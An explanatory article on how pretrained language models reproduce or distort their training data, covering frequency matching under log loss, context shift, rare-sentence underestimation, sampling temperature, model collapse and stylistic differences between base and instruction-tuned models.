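# Which properties of its training data a pretrained language model reproduces and which it distorts

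## What it means for a model to reproduce its training data

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers fit it to a large collection of documents, the training corpus, by making it predict each document one piece at a time. The text it later produces carries many properties of that corpus, including its facts, its errors, its style, and the jobs it pairs with men or with women. Some of these properties appear at close to their original rate, while others become stronger or weaker, and anyone who hopes to give a model good values by choosing its training text needs to know which. But "rate" is hard to define here, because a model that mostly answers questions produces a kind of text that makes up only a small part of its corpus.

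### From documents to an assistant

Language models process text as tokens, short strings of characters that are often a whole common word or a fragment of a rarer one. In the first phase of training, pretraining, the model receives the opening of a document, such as a book, a news article, code or a forum conversation, and learns to predict what follows (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026, *The Persona Selection Model*). The result is a base model. Given any text, called the prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. These probabilities are the model's conditional distribution for that prompt. To generate text, a program draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the prompt and repeats.

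A base model tends to continue a prompt with more of the same kind of text, whether that is a recipe or a quarrel. It can serve as a crude assistant if the prompt looks like a transcript of a conversation with a helpful one. Marks and colleagues mention an early prompt made of fourteen such conversations. Prompting doesn't change the model's parameters; it only makes different continuations probable. In post-training, developers do adjust the parameters, using example dialogues, preferences between pairs of answers, and tasks whose results a program can check, until the assistant replies the way they want.

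A stage called midtraining now usually comes between the two. It is the last part of base-model training and uses a smaller, more carefully selected body of text. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, calls this stage "capability-oriented continued pre-training" and reports using about 600 billion tokens for it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model family that the Allen Institute for AI released with all its training data. The models went through up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion of midtraining, then another 50 or 100 billion that taught them to handle long documents.

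Midtraining blurs the distinction between pretraining and post-training data. The Olmo 3 midtraining mix deliberately includes millions of instructions with answers, as well as worked reasoning, much of it machine-written. The base model's corpus therefore already contains examples of the behaviour that post-training later reinforces, so ordinary web pages are the wrong text to compare an Olmo 3 base model with.

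### The training objective

For a document with tokens y₁ to y_T, pretraining minimises the cross-entropy, also called the log loss:

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The loss on each token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A token given probability 1 has a loss of 0, and a token given probability 1 in 100 has a loss of about 4.6 (with natural logarithms). Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to lower the total loss.

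Now take a single context, and let qᵢ be the share of cases in which continuation i follows it in the corpus, while pᵢ is the model's probability for i. The average cost in that context is

−Σᵢ qᵢ log pᵢ = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

H(q), the entropy of the corpus shares, does not depend on the model. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities equal the shares. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) uses the same identity to explain why pretraining pulls a model's confidence towards the frequencies in its data.

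Suppose a sentence opening continues with "tea" 70% of the time and with "coffee" 30%. A model that gives tea a probability of 0.7 and coffee 0.3 has an average loss of 0.611. If it gives tea 0.5, the loss rises to 0.693. If it gives tea 0.9, the loss is 0.765, because each coffee then adds a large loss. A model that gave tea a probability of 1 would have infinite loss at the first coffee. The average loss is lowest under frequency matching, where the model gives each continuation a probability equal to its share of the data. The formula does not account for whether a continuation is true or polite, and it gives no bonus for picking the most common one.

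The matching holds within each context, but long contexts almost never repeat, so a model usually can't copy the share of each continuation directly from the data. It has to estimate these shares from similar contexts, and training determines which contexts count as similar.

*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) reports on four small models fine-tuned on facts with two conflicting answers. The two answers ended up almost level, at 0.43 and 0.41 in one model and 0.34 and 0.35 in another, while a fact without a rival answer got 0.60 to 0.66. Frequency matching predicts this near-tie if both answers had equal weight in the training text. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) uses frequency matching as its null hypothesis, under which a correct answer that competes with K different errors should get 1/(K+1).

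Broader evidence comes from calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that training on log loss should produce calibration. If a model were 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60%, lowering the probability of its top answer would reduce the loss, and training would probably have made such a simple adjustment already. They ran more than 650 experiments on models from four families. Nearly all the base models that answered without reasoning first were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. This supports frequency matching less strongly than it may seem to, because calibration compares a model's answers with the correct answers rather than with its corpus. It is also an average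 over many questions, so a forecaster who gives the yearly chance of rain every morning is calibrated too.

### Where output can part from the corpus

The first departure happens before training, when developers select the corpus. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion crawled web documents. Filtering for spam, language and length left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, of which 3.15 billion entered the final mix. A classifier scored the quality of each page, using instructions with answers, plain-language explanations and chatbot conversations as its examples of good text. In the report's illustration, the lowest-scoring 40% of pages are dropped and the highest-scoring 5% appear seven times. The mix also shifts strongly towards science and software. A corpus made this way leans towards explanatory prose, and anyone who compared the model's output with the raw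 web would mistakenly attribute that lean to the model.

Learning is also imperfect, and small errors can build up because a model in use continues its own text rather than a human author's. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) cites a worst-case limit of ε + √(εt) on the error in the spread of a model's predictions at step t, where ε is the model's divergence from the true distribution. With ε at 0.01, the limit is 0.11 at the first token and just over 1 at the hundredth. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) likewise proves that a nearly accurate model may drift without bound over a long output. Both results describe what can happen, and the usual drift may be much smaller.

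The prompt also sets the context, which can change a feature's frequency several-fold even when the model has learned perfectly. Sampling settings matter too. For instance, a low temperature skews the text by favouring likely tokens over unlikely ones, even when the model's probabilities are exact.

Post-training differs from all of these because part of it replaces the objective. Fine-tuning on example answers keeps the log loss, but training on preferences or rewards replaces it. If one answer gets a slightly higher reward than another, the model maximises reward by giving that answer every time. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found that the base version and the one fine-tuned on examples were much better calibrated than the one that had also gone through preference training.

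Post-training can also shift a model's output further than the word counts in its data would suggest. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had Olmo 3 write about workers of unstated gender. The odds that the model made the worker a woman rose to 2.31 times the base model's after fine-tuning on examples, and to 3.14 times by the last stage. Yet female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7% in the fine-tuning text. Some of the first increase may come from the prompt, which was worded differently for the base model. The post-trained versions all received the same prompt, so its wording can't explain the later increase.

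### Measuring the difference

A model amplifies a property when the property is stronger or more frequent in the output than in the comparable part of the corpus, and attenuates it when it is weaker or less frequent. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) measures both with the amplification ratio, which is a feature's frequency in the output divided by its frequency in the corpus. A ratio of 1 means the model reproduces that frequency faithfully. An older measure subtracts a feature's share of the training data from its share of the output. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) applied it to a system that labels photographs. Women were 66% of the people cooking in the system's training images and 84% in its predictions, a difference of 18 percentage points.

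The two measures can give very different impressions. In the cooking case, the ratio for women is 1.27, which seems small, but the ratio for men is 0.47, because their share fell from 34% to 16%. The ratio also becomes unstable for rare features. Mahapatra's most extreme ratio is about 2,097, for section headers in the output of a small instruction-tuned model from the Allen Institute. Headers have a frequency of 0.000042% in the baseline, a sample of the institute's Dolma corpus, so their frequency in the output is roughly 0.09%. The same output would have a ratio of about 2.6 if the baseline were the Pile, another open corpus that Mahapatra sampled, where the frequency is 0.034%.

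Both measures also need a reference point, which could be the training corpus, living people or the truth. These can differ widely, as causes of death show. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* compares deaths in the United States in 2023 with news coverage of them. According to Ara's *What do we die of?*, heart disease accounts for 29% of deaths and 4.1% of the relevant coverage in the New York Times, while terrorism accounts for under 0.001% of deaths and 18% of coverage. WordDisk's *Causes of death in USA vs. media coverage* reproduces an earlier round of Our World in Data's comparison, which also includes Google searches. In that round, cancer makes up just under a third of deaths, 37% of searches and 13 to 14% of coverage in two newspapers.

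If a model trained only on those two newspapers named cancer in 13% of the deaths it wrote about, it would be faithful to its corpus but would understate cancer's actual share of deaths by more than half. It would fall even further below the public's interest in cancer, if searches are a fair measure of that interest. Post-training that raised the figure to 32% would amplify what was in the corpus while bringing the model closer to the truth. The gap between text and reality extends beyond causes of death. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) points out that writers leave ordinary events unstated and discuss unusual ones at length, so how often text describes an event is a poor guide to how often it happens.

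### A faithful model that looks distorted

Even when the corpus is the agreed reference, a comparison can be badly wrong. For example, a corpus of a million documents might include 100,000 explanatory ones, of which 40% (40,000) contain a bulleted list. If 1% of the other 900,000 documents (9,000) also contain one, lists occur in 49,000 documents, or 4.9% of the corpus.

Suppose that a model has learned every conditional distribution exactly, and that its users ask only for explanations. It will use lists 40% of the time. Compared with the overall corpus rate of 4.9%, that is an amplification ratio of about 8, even though the model has distorted nothing. The cause is context shift, a difference between the contexts in which people use the model and the mix of contexts in its corpus. The corpus rate is Σ w(c)·r(c), where w(c) is the weight of context c in the corpus and r(c) is the rate of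 lists within that context. The faithful model's output rate is Σ u(c)·r(c), which has the same rates r(c) but takes its weights u(c) from the users.

The same error can hide a real distortion, or even reverse its direction:

| Share of the model's explanations with a list | Ratio to the whole corpus (4.9%) | Ratio to explanatory documents (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 8.2 | 1.0 |
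| 60% | 12.2 | 1.5 |

A model can appear to amplify lists fourfold even when it uses them half as often as it should. This matters for Mahapatra's comparison, in which the outputs come from 15 prompts that all call for expository essays, on subjects such as remote work and renewable energy, while the baselines come from whole corpora. Mahapatra attributes the extreme ratios mainly to context shift, together with a tendency of lists and headers to prompt more lists and headers, but acknowledges that no experiment has yet verified the mechanism.

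*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) measured this effect in an image generator, Stable Diffusion, by comparing the gender balance of 62 occupations in its output and its training images. In the initial comparison, the generated images were 12.57 percentage points further from an even split than the training images. But the prompts never mentioned gender, while 59.5% of the training captions did. Captions mentioned it most often when it was unexpected for the occupation: they stated it for 68% of female mechanics and 30% of male ones. Engineers were 25% female in the training images overall, but 10% female both in the training images whose captions left gender out and in the generated images.

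Excluding captions that state a gender cut the average gap to 8.66 points, and also choosing captions worded like the prompts cut it to 4.35. Using the training captions themselves as prompts cut it to 0.68. That last figure somewhat understates the gap, because a caption that mentions a woman largely determines the gender the model produces. For captions that don't state a gender, the gap was 2.05 points, which is small but apparently real.

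A claim of distortion therefore needs a matched context. The 2017 cooking result depends on Zhao and colleagues' assumption that their test images had the same distribution as the training images. The matter is less settled for language models. On gender, *How far can bias go?* (2024) finds that a base model's proportions are close to those of its corpus, yet women are under-represented in every occupation. The cleanest test available for text is to give a model the openings of real corpus documents and compare its continuations with the original ones, because any remaining gap cannot come from the prompt.

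## Rare sentences and the effect of sampling settings

Nobody knows the true probability of a particular English sentence, and even a test that has a model continue real documents cannot reveal it. This matters most for rare sentences, and nearly all sentences are rare. Suppose a sentence has ten positions, each filled by one of ten equally likely words. There are then 10 billion possible sentences, each with a probability of one in 10 billion, yet one of them is certain to appear. Probability in real language is spread much less evenly, but a large share of it still belongs to the many sentences that almost never recur.

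A standard estimate of the chance that the next item drawn will be new is N₁/N, where N is the sample size and N₁ is the number of items that have occurred exactly once. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) applied this estimate to OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. After 10 million draws, the next sequence of three or more tokens was still quite likely to be new. Far larger corpora also lack many of the sequences found in new text. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) compared the 334 billion tokens of the Pile with human writing from a later date. Only 5% of the two-token sequences in the later writing were missing from the Pile, but 98% of the ten-token sequences were.

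A model can't learn how probable rare sentences are by counting them. LeBrun and colleagues contrast a sentence about a pond full of Diet Coke with a string of jumbled word fragments. Neither has probably ever occurred in any corpus, but the first is far more probable as English, and a good model has to assign it a much higher probability.

### A language with known probabilities

To get round the missing true figures, LeBrun and colleagues made an artificial language. They trained a GPT-2-medium model, which has a few hundred million parameters, from scratch on 1.5 million OpenWebText sentences, and then treated its output as the language. Since this model gives every string a probability, they could compute the exact probability p_L(x) of any sentence x. They drew 1 million sentences from it and trained new models on them, some of the GPT-2 type and one LSTM, an older kind of network. Then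 they drew 500,000 fresh sentences and computed, for each,

error(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_L(x)

where p_M(x) is the new model's probability. An error of 0 is perfect, and with natural logarithms an error of −0.69 means that the model makes the sentence half as probable as it should be.

Some underestimation is unavoidable because the error, averaged over sentences from the language, equals −KL(p_L ‖ p_M), which is negative for any imperfect model. The results showing which sentences lost probability and which sequences gained it are more informative.

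The new models underestimated the probability of most of the fresh sentences, and the rarer the sentence, the larger the error. Rare sentences also tend to be long, so small errors on each token add up, but the total error grew faster with length than this would explain. GPT-2-medium did only slightly better than GPT-2-small.

After about five passes through the data, GPT-2-medium gave both common and rare training sentences almost exactly their true probabilities. It still made errors on unseen sentences, and the gap in error between common and rare ones stayed about the same. Training on 30 million sentences in fresh batches reduced the errors at first, but they then levelled off.

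The models gave too little probability to rare but well-formed sentences and too much to malformed ones. The missing probability had not gone to common sentences. LeBrun and colleagues looked for it by making up to 30 random edits to the test sentences, each of which swapped, deleted, inserted or replaced a token. After a few edits the probability estimates were about right, and after more edits they were too high. The models also gave too much probability to strings of randomly chosen tokens.

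These models were small, had little training data, and learned from another model's output rather than from English. LeBrun and colleagues expect English to be harder to learn, because most of their new models had the same architecture as the model that produced that output. Still, a 2022 result on models of this size doesn't show what happens in models a hundred times larger.

### Larger models

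The same design won't work directly on English, but an indirect test is possible. If a model has learned human text exactly, the average unpredictability (entropy) of its output should equal its log loss on human text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* reports this comparison for base models with up to 72 billion parameters. On Wikipedia passages and stories, the entropy of the output rose above the log loss as the text got longer, a sign that the models were drifting into text unlike their corpus.

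Increasing model size reduced the mismatch only a little. In the newer model families, the mismatch shrank roughly as size to the power −0.13 for prose and about −0.35 for code, so a model ten times larger has about 26% less of it on prose and 55% less on code. The proposed explanation involves tokens that appeared only once in training and disrupt the model's output when it later generates them. If the r-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/r^α, the chance of generating such a token falls with the number of training examples m as m^(1/α − 1). Ten times the data therefore cuts this chance by just over half for the code, where α is 1.5, and by about a fifth for the stories, where α is 1.11. The match between theory and measurement is encouraging, but it is based on three datasets.

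Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*, come closer to the artificial-language design. They treated the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 as the true distribution and trained a 135-million-parameter model on 10 million of its texts. SmolLM2's texts had an average log-probability of −4.01 under the small model, while the small model's texts averaged −5.60 under SmolLM2. Average log-probability is highest under the distribution that generated the texts, so SmolLM2's texts must average at least −4.01 under SmolLM2 itself. The small model's texts fall well below that, as one would expect if it gave too much probability to malformed text. The reference model is larger than in LeBrun and colleagues' experiment, but the model trained on its texts is not.

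### Temperature, top-k and top-p

Because malformed continuations get too much probability, developers rarely sample from a model's probabilities as they stand. Temperature, the most common adjustment, changes each probability pᵢ to

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At T = 1 nothing changes. Lower values favour likely tokens, and as T approaches 0 the procedure becomes greedy choice, which always takes the most probable token. Two other settings cut off the tail altogether. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, while top-p (also called nucleus sampling) keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total reaches p. Both then rescale what is left:

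pᵢ′ = pᵢ / Σⱼ∈S pⱼ for i in the kept set S, and 0 otherwise

If a context has two possible continuations with probabilities of 70% and 30%, the ratio between them is 2.33. At a temperature of 0.7, the ratio becomes 2.33^(1/0.7), or about 3.35, which gives a split of 77% to 23%. The last column below shows the effect of the same settings on a context with a long tail, where one continuation has a probability of 50% and 500 rare ones have 0.1% each.

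| Setting | The 70/30 split becomes | Combined share of the 500 rare continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no cut-off | 70/30 | 50% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 77/23 | 6.5% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 84/16 | 0.2% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 70/30 | 8.9% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 70/30 | 44% |
| Greedy choice | 100/0 | 0% |

A temperature of 0.7 barely changes the two-way split but removes most of the tail of rare options. The effect also accumulates over a text. In a passage with ten independent 70/30 choices, the model picks the majority option all ten times in 2.8% of cases at temperature 1, 7% at 0.7, 18% at 0.5 and 100% with greedy decoding.

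In *GRAFT*, Yang and Pan (2026) counted words that occur less than about ten times per million, which together make up 11% of human text. Changing only the sampling rule raised one GPT-2 model's use of these words from almost none to 1.27 times the human rate. A study of rare features is therefore hard to interpret if it doesn't report its sampling settings.

Sampling settings can't correct the underuse of rare words in continuous diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage at once as numerical vectors and pick words only at the last step. Yang and Pan found that the largest model they tested from one such family, ELF, used common words at close to the human rate, but used words that occur less than once in ten million at only 0.30 times the human rate. This happens because the training objective rewards an average of the candidate words at each position, and the average of a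 rare word and a common one tends to produce the common one. No sampling setting closed the gap, and neither did increasing the model's size from 105 to 652 million parameters.

In ordinary models, a higher temperature makes tokens in the tail more likely, but the tail contains bad tokens as well as rare good ones. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, took the possible next tokens at a point in a text, completed the text from each one, and had another language model judge whether the result was acceptable. Good and bad tokens were mixed far down the probability ranking, so any cut-off either discarded good tokens or admitted bad ones. A cut-off strict enough that 80% of the kept tokens were good discarded most of the good alternatives, and larger models did not reliably lose fewer. Raising the temperature increased the share of bad tokens faster than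 it recovered rare good ones.

That experiment compares the output with a judge's opinion of what is acceptable rather than with the corpus, so it doesn't measure faithfulness directly. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* measures it directly and finds a similar trade-off. A temperature below 1 brings the entropy of the output down towards that of human text, but it raises the log loss on human text because the model now covers less of it. Models of different sizes in a family needed about the same temperature. Post-training narrows the output in a similar way, often called mode collapse, even when the temperature isn't lowered.

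### Word frequencies, length and repetition

Summary statistics of a text can look right even when the probabilities of individual sentences are wrong. Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity*, trained several models on English Wikipedia and compared 1 million samples from each with 1 million held-out texts. They measured the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and at most 1. For their main transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, the gaps were:

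| Property | Temperature 1, no cut-off | Top-p | Beam sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency by rank | 0.004 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Text length | 0.031 | 0.034 | 0.481 |
| Share of function words | 0.023 | 0.062 | 0.323 |
| Share of numbers and punctuation | 0.081 | 0.065 | 0.205 |

Beam sampling, which keeps several partial texts at each step and discards the less probable ones, badly distorted length and function words. Plain sampling from the same model reproduced all four properties fairly closely, but it did less well on how fast new words appear as a text continues. Top-p sampling matched this rate best, though the fit worsened in longer texts.

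Conformity to Zipf's law, a popular benchmark for this sort of comparison, is weak evidence that a model is faithful to its training data. The law holds that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the first. Meister and Cotterell found that human text was 0.148 away from the best-fitting Zipf curve, while the closest fit came from a crude trigram model whose output was the worst of all. *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models* (2025) shows that even randomly typed characters, split into "words" by spaces, approximately follow the law.

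Recent comparisons find that human and machine text differ more in their phrases than in their single words. In *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), the frequency curves of single words look very similar for the two, but those of longer phrases diverge, and the machine text is more repetitive. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) reports that machine text is easier to compress than human text, and that the difference grows with length. Both results concern finished output, so post-training and sampling settings may account for much of these differences.

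Merrill and colleagues avoided the effects of post-training by studying Pythia, a family of base models trained on the Pile. In unprompted text from the largest model, 93% of ten-token sequences were absent from the Pile, against 98% in human writing, so the model repeated long phrases from its corpus more often. Yet 8% of its two-token sequences were new, against 5% for humans. At a sampling temperature of 0.5, the share of new ten-token sequences fell to 71%. The human baseline consisted of Reddit posts and scientific papers, while much of what the model copied was software licences and standard code, so some of the gap probably comes from comparing different kinds of text. The pattern for short sequences also depends on the model, since McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) found in *How much do language models copy from their training data?* that smaller models trained on less data produced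 fewer new two-token sequences than humans did.

Much less is known about structure over long distances. In human writing, the correlation between words falls slowly with the distance between them, approximately as a power law. Earlier researchers conjectured that whether generated text shares this property depends on the model. *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them* (2025) reports that the statistics of generated text change abruptly at a temperature of about 0.8, whereas an earlier study of GPT-2 found the change at 0.1. Because these estimates differ so much, it's too early to say whether models reproduce this property.

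### Training on model output

Rare text that a model fails to reproduce can be lost permanently when the model's output is used to train the next one. Developers already train on model output deliberately, as in the Olmo 3 midtraining mix, and more of it enters web corpora by accident. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of language models, each on text generated by the previous one. Less common text dropped out, and nearly all the later models tended to repeat phrases. The researchers called this result model collapse.

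When models are trained on the output of earlier models, rare sentences can disappear by chance alone. If a model only copies frequencies and generates a corpus the same size as its training corpus, a sentence that occurs once in the training corpus has a 37% chance of not appearing in the new one. Once it disappears, it can't come back, and after five rounds of training and generation the chance that it is gone reaches 73%. Real models can produce sentences outside their training data, so they are less likely to lose a sentence permanently, but they introduce other errors. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of error: finite samples, models that cannot represent the true distribution, and training that doesn't find the best available fit.

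Sampling settings speed this up. If every model in the chain learns perfectly but generates at a temperature of 0.7, a 70/30 split becomes 77/23 in the first round, 85/15 in the second and more than 99/1 by the fifth. In Cha and Cho's experiment, which added a single round, lowering the temperature did far more damage than the copying itself. They inserted an intermediate model between SmolLM2 and the small model and measured how much log-probability SmolLM2's texts lost under the small model. The loss was 0.03 when the intermediate model generated its text at temperature 1 and 0.33 when it did so at 0.8.

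The main reply to Shumailov and colleagues is that real corpora grow, and developers can keep the old text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that collapse occurred when each round of synthetic text replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to the original human text. This is a strong objection to the more alarming forecasts, but they define "collapse" as test error that grows without limit. They distinguish it from concentration on a few typical outputs and from the amplification of earlier models' errors. A model could have a stable average error and still lose rare sentences, because each contributes little to the average.

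Later work has further limited this reassurance. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), a model trained on the accumulated mixture can still end up worse than one trained only on the real data, because synthetic text makes up a growing share of the total. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that existing remedies assume that the developer controls the training loop, knows which model generated the text, or has labels for it. Someone who collects pages from the open web may meet none of these conditions.

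## Writing style and grammar

A model can misestimate the probability of rare sentences and still reproduce the style of a text, because style depends on features that occur many times in every document, such as pronouns, past tenses and abstract nouns. A large corpus contains a huge number of examples of these features, so frequency matching predicts that a base model will use them at about the human rate for the kind of text it is continuing. If so, the style of AI assistants, with its lists, strings of nouns and words such as "delve", must come from a later training step or from the prompts.

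### Measuring style

News, fiction and conversation differ in grammar as well as vocabulary. Linguists call such varieties registers, and they often compare them by multidimensional analysis, a method that the linguist Douglas Biber introduced in 1988. A program counts 67 features in each text and converts each count to a standard score, which is its distance from the average in standard deviations. Factor analysis then finds groups of features that rise and fall together. Past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, for instance, are both common in stories and rare in legal contracts, so both belong to a dimension that Biber interpreted as narrative. A text's position on a dimension is a weighted sum of its standard scores:

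D = Σⱼ wⱼ·zⱼ

Biber found six dimensions for English. One runs from involved text, such as a chat between friends, to informational text, such as an encyclopedia entry. Another runs from references that depend on the situation ("over there") to references that the text makes explicit.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, used Biber's features to compare models' writing with people's. They took two consecutive chunks of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, ranging from podcast transcripts to academic articles. Six models received the first chunk and wrote 500 more words in the same style. The researchers then compared each continuation with the human author's second chunk.

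The base versions of Llama 3 used most features about as often as humans did. The instruction-tuned versions did not, and GPT-4o, which is also instruction-tuned, differed even more from humans. Compared with the human authors, GPT-4o used present participial clauses (as in "smiling, she opened the door") 5.3 times as often, nominalisations such as "development" 2.1 times as often, and passives that don't name an agent about half as often. Larger models in a family had much the same style as smaller ones. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features, could tell base Llama text from human text only about 75% of the time, but did far better on the instruction-tuned models. A classifier that could also use combinations of features identified base-model text more often, so base models do differ from people.

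The vocabulary showed the same split. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its outputs. The smaller base Llama's most overused word was "Deborah", mainly because the model got stuck in a loop and repeated it 308 times in one document.

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) used a similar design with more models and a second language. Its English material, described in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, consists of 500 British texts. The first 500 words of each text served as the prompt, and the remaining 1,500 or so as the human reference. Human authors also change style within a text, so the benchmark divides a model's average shift on each of the six dimensions by the standard error of the shift between the two parts of the human texts. It then combines the results into one distance.

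Most models wrote texts that were more informational than the human texts and had more explicit references, but they reproduced the narrative dimension fairly well. The base version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, came closest to the human texts. Its texts differed from them about as little as the two parts of the human texts differed from each other. An older base model, OpenAI's davinci-002, also did well, especially on explicit reference.

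Czech was much harder. Milička and colleagues used 676 Czech texts and eight dimensions designed for that language. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, had a distance close to 40, which even the worst models in English barely exceeded. Part of this gap comes from the scoring. The standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows, and the combined distance grows with the number of dimensions, so shifts of the same size would score about a third higher in Czech. The rest is probably real. The researchers cite figures for GPT-3, whose training data was 93% English, with every other language except French and German below 1%. Most base models could not write usable Czech and instead repeated fragments or switched to English.

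Both studies use human texts as a stand-in for the training corpus, and both tested models from early 2025 or before. For English, though, both found that a good base model, given the opening of a real text, continues in roughly the right register, while its instruction-tuned version drifts away from it.

An opening of 500 words provides the style along with the topic. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, described only the situation, for example an online forum for stories and the story idea that a user had posted. They tested seven instruction-tuned open models on conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, fiction and news. To compare 600 generated texts with human ones across all 67 features, they used the maximum mean discrepancy:

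MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2·mean k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are human texts, y and y′ are generated texts, and k measures how similar the features of two texts are. The result is zero if the two samples match and grows as they become more different.

Two samples of human text rarely differed by more than about 0.0025. Every model's text differed from human text by more than that in every register, and conversation was especially hard to match. Showing a model up to three human examples usually helped only a little. The generated texts also varied less than the human ones in all five registers except conversation. Sampling settings can't explain the lower variation, because the researchers sampled at temperature 1 with no cut-off. The experiment can't show which training step caused the difference, because it included no base models, which tend not to follow such instructions.

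### Headings, lists and semicolons

Mahapatra disputes that post-training is the source of AI style. The study measured 24 features in 1,000 essays from each of 13 models. Some of the average amplification ratios are below, with each feature's frequency in the two baseline corpora.

| Feature | Mean amplification ratio | Frequency in the Pile | Frequency in Dolma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings | 169 | 0.034% | 0.000042% |
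| "In conclusion" | 50 | 0.0014% | 0.00046% |
| "Delve into" | 37 | 0.00006% | 0.00042% |
| Bullet points | 31 | 0.112% | 0.0089% |
| Numbered lists | 19 | 0.058% | 0.027% |
| Em dashes | 0.18 | 0.038% | 0.074% |
| Semicolons | 0.03 | 0.876% | 0.140% |

Of these models, only GPT-4o-mini used em dashes more often than the baseline, at 1.29 times its rate, even though em dashes have a reputation as a sign of AI writing.

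The choice of baseline affects the results for semicolons as well as headings. Semicolons are six times as common in the Pile as in Dolma, possibly because the Pile contains a lot of code, where semicolons end statements. Measured against Dolma, the average semicolon ratio would be nearer 0.2. The Pile's figure for "delve into" corresponds to about 18 occurrences in the 30 million tokens sampled.

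Mahapatra's claim about post-training rests on four models, each tested in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The figures are mean amplification ratios across the features:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | 0.46 |
| Mean | 6.85 | 33.27 | 0.47 |

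Mahapatra concludes from the lack of statistically significant differences that post-training doesn't contribute to the distortion. But a non-significant difference isn't evidence of equality, particularly with only four pairs, and the mean ratio rises almost fivefold. The overall p-value of 0.47 is the average of the other four p-values, which isn't a valid significance test. OLMo accounts for most of the increase, and headings alone make up more than four-fifths of its ratio of 104.60. Without OLMo, the mean still rises from 6.43 to 9.50, although the ratio falls slightly for one of the three remaining models. The data lean towards an effect of post-training but can't settle the question.

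The mean ratio is also a poor summary. Bullet points at 31 times their corpus frequency and semicolons at about one thirty-first are equally large departures in opposite directions, yet their mean is about 15. A model could stop using semicolons and hardly change its score. Mahapatra's proposed remedy adds a reward for less predictable output to the pretraining loss. In a small model, the strongest version moved the mean from 0.63 to 0.78, closer to the ideal of 1, but ten of the 24 features never appeared in the model's output and "robust" was 4.6 times as common as in the corpus. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 48 to 787.

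Context shift inflates all the ratios, but it can't explain differences between models, because every model received the same prompts. Pythia-410M, a base model trained on the Pile, had a mean ratio of only 1.13. When Mahapatra trained another model of this design from scratch on part of the Pile, it wrote no headings and almost no bullet points. If requests for essays were enough to produce these features, this model should have produced them too. It may have been too small to treat the prompt as a request. Or newer base models may have learned the format from chatbot text or instruction data in their corpora, like that in the Olmo 3 midtraining mix. In that case, comparing base and instruction-tuned versions would understate how much assistant-style data contributes.

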